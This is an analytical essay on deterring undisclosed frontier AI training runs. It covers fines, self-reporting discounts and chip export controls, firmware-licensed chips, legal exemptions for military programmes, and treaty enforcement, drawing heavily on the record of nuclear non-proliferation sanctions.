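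A discount gives a company a reason to confess only if the share of the fine it would still pay is smaller than its chance of being caught, whatever the size of the fine. With a $600 million fine and a 30% chance of being caught, staying silent costs the company $180 million on average. If confessing reduces the fine to 20%, the company pays $120 million and has a reason to come forward. If confessing only halves the fine, the company would pay $300 million, so it would keep quiet. Halving the fine attracts only companies that think they are more likely than not to be caught.

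A discount for confessing can also undo the deterrent effect of the full fine. Suppose the fine is $600 million and the chance of being caught is 60%, so concealment costs $360 million on average, more than the $300 million gain. If the regulator charges companies that confess only 40% of the fine, a company can hide its run for 180 days, collect the gain, confess, pay $240 million and keep $60 million. To attract confessions without making this plan profitable, the regulator must charge between 50% of the fine (the gain divided by the fine) and 60% (the chance of being caught).

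If the chance of being caught is below 50%, no share meets both conditions. But the full fine was not deterring the company in that case anyway, so the discount sacrifices little deterrence and the regulator at least finds out about the model. The regulator can also limit the discount to early confessions. After 30 days the hypothetical developer would have gained only about $50 million from silence, so even a payment of $120 million would leave it worse off than if it had reported on time. The offer should lapse once the regulator starts asking about the run, since otherwise a company would wait for the first letter before confessing.

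South Korea's 2004 admission of its enrichment experiments fits the condition fairly well. A new agreement had made the experiments harder to hide, which raised *p*, the chance of detection. After the admission, the IAEA's board declined to find the country non-compliant, so the share of the penalty it faced was zero.

Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, observe that self-reporting schemes for companies reduce the company's sanctions and often also protect the employees who took part, while schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. Yet the two kinds of scheme should reinforce each other. If offering immunity to engineers raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 55%, it would become worthwhile for the company to accept the offer to halve its penalty that it had rejected. Cartel enforcement works in a similar way, because each member of a price-fixing group worries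 that another will confess first. A developer that trains alone has no co-conspirators, so the risk of being reported would have to come from its staff and its cloud provider.

### What the threat of nuclear sanctions achieved

AI laws are too new to show whether their penalties deter anyone, but American nuclear sanctions have a record of several decades, which looks poor at first. The political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases of sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes already under way, and the sanctions succeeded in three, or about 14%. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss this count in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* with his replies.

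*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argued that this count leaves out the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred. Rational leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme. If their country depends heavily on the United States and they believe the threat, they do not start. Because of this selection effect, the count includes only countries that went ahead, which have little to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail.

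Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can greatly understate how well sanctions deter. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fourteen depend on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other six go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Imposed sanctions worked in one case out of six, but the threat or use of sanctions stopped 15 of the 20 governments. Similarly, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out in his review, we can learn little about how many drivers slowed down to avoid a speeding ticket by counting the tickets issued.

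To test the argument, Miller ran a statistical analysis on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied the abandoned weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He treated trade with the United States, American aid and the presence of American troops as sources of dependence. He argued that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress had written penalties into law and the United States had begun to impose them regularly.

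According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, written while he taught there, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq began one afterwards. Neither depended much on the United States. Miller found that the threat of US sanctions rarely reversed a decision already taken, but could do so if a government had misjudged it. South Korea and Taiwan had not expected sanctions because they started their programmes before Congress passed its laws. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down because the sanctions were much broader than they had foreseen.

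In a later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with civilian nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme attracts monitoring, which raises *p* by making a secret weapons programme easier to detect. It also raises *F*, because the country has more to lose from sanctions. A developer that rents its chips from a large cloud company and sells to European customers is in a similar position, since the cloud company holds records of its chip use and the Commission can fine the developer a share of its revenue.

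The selection effect also makes it hard to judge whether an AI law is working. A regulator that has fined nobody may have deterred every developer or failed to detect any violations. To find out which, it would need evidence that does not depend on complaints and tips, such as inspections of randomly chosen data centres.

### Objections to Miller's findings

The reviewers in the 2019 roundtable mostly found the argument about sanctions convincing, but they doubted that the effect of sanctions could be separated from the effects of other events of the 1970s. Fuhrmann suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, might account for part of the difference Miller found between the years before and after 1976. Miller answered that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the American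 laws mostly did not. His statistical results also held when he controlled for ratification of the treaty. Ratification and dependence on the United States each reduced the odds that a country would pursue the bomb.

Julia Macdonald raised a similar point about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that began to restrict sales of nuclear technology at about the same time. Miller replied that export controls should have held back all countries, but the countries that stopped starting weapons programmes were those aligned with the United States. This is his best answer, because the rival explanation does not predict that pattern.

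Macdonald's other criticism is harder to answer. Miller judged whether a threat was credible largely by whether the government gave in to it. But a government may believe a threat and continue anyway, as Taiwan may have done in the hope of keeping its work secret. A government may also give in for domestic reasons. Miller agreed that he would have liked more evidence from inside these governments, and blamed the shortage of declassified papers and his limited language skills.

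The historian Jayita Sarkar made the broadest criticism of the sanctions laws. She listed exceptions that American officials had made, including waivers that allowed nuclear fuel shipments to India to continue and leniency toward Pakistan during the Afghan war, and concluded that the laws calmed members of Congress "but in reality did little". Miller conceded that enforcement was uneven, but noted that European allies of the United States had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and that he knew of no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards.

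A country with American troops on its soil has much to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but the troops also protect it, so it has less need of a bomb. Miller counts troops as a source of vulnerability, so his measure does not easily separate countries that feared sanctions from countries that felt safe. South Korea and Taiwan are clearer cases, since both sought the bomb despite their ties to the United States and gave up the effort under pressure.

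The threat of sanctions therefore seems to have prevented some weapons programmes, and Bell (2023) lists this among the results that scholars have established about American policy. The number it prevented is much less certain, because only a dozen or so countries began programmes in the relevant period, and several things changed at once in the 1970s.

### Punishing those who comply

Becker's condition assumes that a company or country that obeys the law pays nothing. Miller warned in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for an American security think tank, that the United States had repeatedly broken this assumption:

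- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but severe sanctions stayed in place, and the United States invaded in 2003.
- North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while Washington kept delaying the benefits it had promised. North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme during that time.
- Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO's air campaign helped to overthrow its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi.
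- Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when the Trump administration left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

The effect on deterrence is easy to calculate. If an honest company faces a probability *q* of the same penalty, only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to be honest, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > G

If the hypothetical developer faces a $600 million fine and has a 20% chance of being punished even when it fully complies, the chance of punishment needed to deter a breach rises from 50% to 70%. Fining developers based on an unreliable test would therefore weaken deterrence, as well as being unjust.

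Miller proposed involving Congress early in any agreement, so that it is less likely to pass measures that break the agreement, delivering relief quickly, and no longer withholding relief over unrelated disputes. For an AI law, the equivalent is a written promise that a developer that files on time will not be penalized for what its report contains. Under such a promise, if a report disclosed a dangerous run, the authority could only order the developer to make it safer, not punish it.

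### Automatic and discretionary penalties

Miller credits the mandatory sanctions laws of the 1970s with making the American threat believable. A penalty that officials can choose not to impose deters less than an automatic one, because a company with friends in government will expect leniency. But lawmakers can still weaken an automatic penalty after it is imposed. The sanctions that Bill Clinton imposed on India and Pakistan in May 1998 were about as automatic as a foreign-policy measure can be, yet Congress exempted farm credit within two months, and by October it had let Clinton waive most of the other economic sanctions.

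India and Pakistan tested their bombs even though the penalty was already law. This may be a selection effect, because by the 1990s India no longer depended much on American aid and Pakistan had lost most of its aid in 1990. But if their leaders also guessed that Congress would not keep the sanctions for long, then the penalty *F* in their calculation was a few months of lost credit, not the indefinite penalty in the law. Offenders will discount a penalty if they expect it to be withdrawn because it is too severe to keep.

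The penalty's severity was a problem partly because it hurt the wrong people. American wheat farmers stood to lose one of their largest customers, so their senators voted to protect those sales. The Pressler cut-off of 1990 was narrower, covering mainly aid and arms sales, and most of its military restrictions lasted about eleven years, until September 2001. Two cases cannot prove that narrow penalties last longer, particularly since Washington's need for Pakistan also varied, but the wheat vote is direct evidence that legislators may act against a penalty that hurts their own voters.

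Fines have an advantage here because they cost the public nothing and bring in money. An order to switch off a model that hospitals and ministries relied on would be more like the wheat sanctions, and the developer's customers would lobby to repeal it. Automatic penalties for companies should therefore be fines, and a regulator should decide case by case on any penalty that would harm users.

Legislators could also set an automatic fine that starts small and grows. Suppose the fine for an unreported run starts at $500,000 a day and doubles every 30 days. The company would owe $15 million after 30 days and $945 million after 180 days. The larger amount would deter the hypothetical developer if the chance of punishment were above 32%. A company that missed a deadline through carelessness could correct the mistake while the fine was still small, and Congress or a parliament would have little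 reason to rescue it.

This schedule doesn't deter short concealments. Even if punishment were certain, the total charge would not exceed the total gain, which grows by about $1.7 million a day, until around day 110. Adding a flat charge of $60 million at the start would close the gap, but if the chance of punishment were only 50%, the flat charge would have to be about $195 million. Legislatures are unlikely to impose such a charge automatically on a company whose clerk filed a form a day late. Someone would have to decide whether the company was careless or dishonest, which brings back the discretion the automatic penalty was meant to remove.

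## Imposing penalties on foreign companies and on states

A fine deters a developer only if somebody can collect it. The European Commission can collect from a company that has offices and customers in Europe, but it has much less power over a developer in California or Hangzhou that keeps its model in its own country, and none over a government that trains a model for its own army. An authority can punish an offender abroad only if it controls something the offender needs, such as access to customers or chips.

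### Reaching a company through its market

The European Commission explains that the AI Act's duties apply to a company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. A company based outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. If the company breaks the rules, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

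The maximum fine is a share of worldwide turnover, so it does not depend on how much a company sells in Europe. But a company that sells little there might do better to close its European business than to pay. Suppose the hypothetical developer, with its turnover of $20 billion, earns $400 million of that in Europe and makes a profit of $80 million on it. The maximum fine of $600 million would equal seven and a half years of its European profit.

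The Commission can enforce a fine through national courts against property in the EU, but courts elsewhere do not normally collect fines for a foreign government. The most the EU can collect is therefore roughly the value of what a company owns there plus the value of its future European sales. Large American developers would probably pay because they sell widely in Europe, but a developer that only offers its model as a free download might not.

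If a company never offers a model in Europe, the Commission has no model to withdraw from the market there. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the Act does not cover research and development before release. A company that sells an older model in Europe must still answer questions about whether it complies with the Act, and officials could ask whether it has trained another model that it plans to sell there. A company with no European business can ignore such questions.

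### Denying chips and cloud access

Nearly every frontier developer needs chips that only a few companies can make, so a government with power over those companies can punish developers it could never fine. American firms, led by Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten list the memory makers as SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives the US government more control than any other government has. Europe's main asset is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

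The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

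Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents out "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 32 years to complete the hypothetical run.

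The rule also applies to chips after their sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Thailand that bought its chips lawfully would need an American licence if it later began to serve a Chinese customer above the limit. Operators that already served such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers rented computing used to train models for Chinese companies.

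None of these measures yet penalises undeclared training, because the licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A Chinese developer would need the licence and an American developer would not, regardless of what they reported about their training runs. A company that faces the same penalty whether or not it obeys has no reason to obey, a problem Miller described in American policy towards Iraq and Iran.

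Another Commerce Department tool, the Entity List, does depend on conduct. It names foreign companies and individuals that suppliers may not serve without a licence, which officials usually refuse. Several departments vote on the list. A majority can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one, so a single department can keep a penalty in place. If the government added developers that had hidden a training run and removed them when they reported it, the list would work as a conditional penalty with a termination clause.

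Denying chips to foreign buyers also burdens people who have broken no rule. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think smugglers may use those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports, so a Brazilian university needs a licence where an American cloud company in São Paulo does not. Data centres abroad must also find out who owns their customers, and suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks produce information that a regulator could use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

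The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. The bureau had also asked Congress to change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

A threat to cut off chip exports weakens as the target learns to do without them. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese companies were probably many years behind. Even if he is right, threatening to cut off a chip that the target has already decided not to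 buy would have little effect.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A government can refuse to sell a chip only once. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a design that would let it keep deciding afterwards. The chip works only while a regulator keeps renewing its licence:

1. The regulator issues a small file, the licence, that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
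2. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, its own identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and starts to count down the cycles.
4. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. A regulator that found an undeclared run could stop issuing licences to the developer, without having to seize anything or persuade a foreign court. As with the yearly certificate for Pakistan, the penalty takes effect if the official does nothing.

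Shorter licences would stop training sooner after the finding but would fill a chip's memory faster. Petrie thinks that a chip may have secure memory for only tens or hundreds of used licences. A chip with room for 100 would run out in less than two years on weekly licences and in about eight years on monthly ones. With monthly licences, a developer could go on training for up to a month after the finding, or longer if it had saved up unused licences.

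Petrie estimated that engineers could build a prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the maker could install it on chips already in use within a year, through a firmware update. Chips with stronger protection built into the hardware would take two to four years. Part of the foundation exists already, as the H100 rejects altered or outdated firmware, according to Nvidia's documents.

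In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. Petrie warns that licensing has a similar weakness. If the chip maker signs one faulty version of the firmware, anyone who has not updated can exploit the fault indefinitely. A thief who stole the regulator's key could write licences for everyone, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Physical tampering could also defeat the firmware, though it would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

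*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of proposals for American policy, recommends adding a lock that disables or limits a chip if someone moves it to an unauthorised place. It acknowledges that such features would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips and could not replace export controls. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include firmware-based licensing, and four include a kill switch. Nvidia argued publicly against kill switches in August 2025, soon after Chinese officials had summoned it to explain whether one of its chips contained a backdoor. The company later offered optional software that reports where customers' chips are but does not switch them off.

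Petrie expects little trouble for honest owners, who would file occasional reports and load new licences automatically. They would also lose the rest of a licence when they turned a chip off. A failure at the regulator would be more serious. If 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour stood idle for a day, their users would lose computing worth $4.8 million. Petrie also suggests regulators could delay licences broadly if they discovered a very dangerous capability, which would punish every user for one developer's result.

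The greater drawback may be political. A hospital in Jakarta that bought such chips would depend on a foreign official to renew them, and many governments would prefer a slower chip without that condition. The more often Washington used the power, the faster it would lose customers to Chinese suppliers.

### Programmes that the laws exempt

The European law does not cover AI systems that a government trains for war or pays a company to train. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the text, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, reports that negotiators settled this wording in the final stage of their talks, and expects that national security will be hard to separate from ordinary public security.

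The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a company that sells one model to both an army and the public must still obey the Act. The clause mentions AI systems but not the models inside them, so a lawyer could argue that the developer of a purely military model must give the two-week notice. That argument would be hard to win, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

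California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that trained a secret model for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer and need a published safety framework, but it might have nothing to report in its summaries of internal risk. New York's law is similar. Neither state can regulate a federal laboratory, because the US Constitution does not let states control the federal government's operations.

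Other rules have the same gap. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services for the public, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence. Congress did the reverse in the nuclear laws, aiming its penalties at bombs and leaving most civilian nuclear power alone. If the hypothetical developer had made its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP only for a defence ministry, it could probably have kept silent for 180 days without breaking any AI law now in force.

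Legislators could narrow this gap without publishing secrets. American law already requires the president to report covert operations to the congressional intelligence committees, and Congress could require the same reporting for military training runs above a threshold. Foreign governments would still have to rely on their own intelligence or on a treaty.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would cover government programmes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, so their limits are far stricter than any in current law. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.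 Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre.

The limit on chips supports the ban on large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so an owner could exceed it undetected. Better algorithms would shorten the time needed to match a given model, which is one reason the treaty would also restrict research on more capable AI.

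Members' intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, satellite images, informants and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to those chips. To detect forbidden research, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training used only listed methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

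The search for chips is the weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. By the time an informant reported it, the site might have trained several forbidden models.

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. Depending on its severity, they could then use "other means" of disrupting the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an attack. A government would know roughly what to expect, but members would choose among these steps only after a violation, so the steps would deter less than a penalty fixed in advance.

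The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty. Together they could put great pressure on a third country, particularly by withholding chips. But neither would vote to punish itself, so each would depend on its own intelligence about the other, and its strongest response to a violation would be to leave the treaty and resume training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might face that choice if they suspected a secret project. They also say no government yet has the political will for the treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

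### Sanctions that return without a vote

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have long been able to veto sanctions on themselves or their friends. Diplomats negotiating the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran found a way around this, which became known as "snapback". Resolution 2231 lifted the Council's sanctions on Iran but let any country that took part in the agreement complain of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return.

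A veto could therefore only help to restore the sanctions. Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, could block any resolution to keep the sanctions off, and states friendly to Iran could not override their vetoes.

Britain, France and Germany filed their complaint on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits on enrichment since 2019 and had built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for the stock and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the 15 votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September, and the EU restored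 its own sanctions two days later.

Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the agreement and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, and so had no right to complain. In October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme was over. Most governments treat the sanctions as binding again. But the restored measures include an embargo on major weapons, and Russia and China are the most likely sellers. Both countries can also obstruct the committee that oversees the sanctions, because Council members must agree on who will run it.

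Snapback settled who could impose the penalty, but it could not make anyone apply it, and it left the decision to complain with governments that had other aims. The Europeans waited about six years after the first clear breaches because they hoped to save the agreement, and they acted only weeks before their right to complain ran out. The threat could be used only once, since after September 2025 the Europeans had no further sanctions to restore through the Council.

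A snapback clause needs a rule about who may complain. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the Iran nuclear deal, and 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. An AI treaty could accept complaints only from members that were keeping their own promises, and require each complaint to include a report from independent inspectors. Under these rules, Russia and China might still have objected in 2025, but they would have had to dispute the inspectors' evidence as well as the Europeans' standing.

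### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most for AI, have begun to talk about it, but not about penalties. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel through which each side could warn the other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence journal, points out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a voluntary measure to prevent misunderstandings.

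Such a channel would still need domestic reporting laws, because a government cannot pass on warnings that its own developers have withheld. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other.

The November meetings added a little. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, Bessent said in a speech on the dialogue that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Describing the agreement to CNBC, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower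 promise. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), both countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections, declarations of training runs or consequences for a breach.

The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting, and two Chinese ministries had already objected to it. The next day, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

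The talks may still produce something stronger. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow led to centres in both capitals for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, but only in 1987. Governments can also abandon such measures easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

### Which states could expect leniency

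Under the American nuclear laws, presidents tended to spare countries whose help they needed. If a similar penalty applied to undeclared AI training, countries that supply the chip industry would have the best claim to leniency. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are American partners, and each could also retaliate by delaying shipments of processors, memory or chipmaking machines. The Gulf states that host large data centres for American companies would have some protection, because cutting them off would hurt those companies. China could expect less leniency, but it could bargain with access to its rare-earth minerals and its market.

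Middle-sized countries without such assets would have the least protection. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand already need licences under the November rule, although officials have not accused them of hiding training runs. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions under the rule, but officials have not said how they will decide which countries those are.

The officials in Washington who would make the finding have other interests. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so he would have to weigh any penalty on a Chinese developer against a trade deal he was negotiating.

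Some legal designs could limit this discretion. The United States can demand the return of material and equipment under its nuclear supply agreements if the buyer tests a bomb or breaks its safeguards promises, as Highsmith explains. A contract for chips could contain a similar right, or suspend the buyer's licences automatically while it refused an inspection. Having accepted the condition in advance, the buyer could not easily call it discriminatory. But the seller must still choose to use the right, and a government that values the buyer may never do so.

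Rules that need the agreement of many countries are harder, though not impossible, for one government to bend. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear material. It has made one exception, for India, after heavy lobbying by the United States.

Highsmith also notes that an American president could veto UN sanctions on an ally but might hesitate to veto a resolution that only condemned it, to keep American treatment of proliferation somewhat consistent. Condemnation alone has some force, since even North Korea and Iran have resented it. A treaty could use this by having its inspectors publish their finding before any government decided on a penalty. An ally might still escape sanctions, but the governments protecting it would have to explain why in public.
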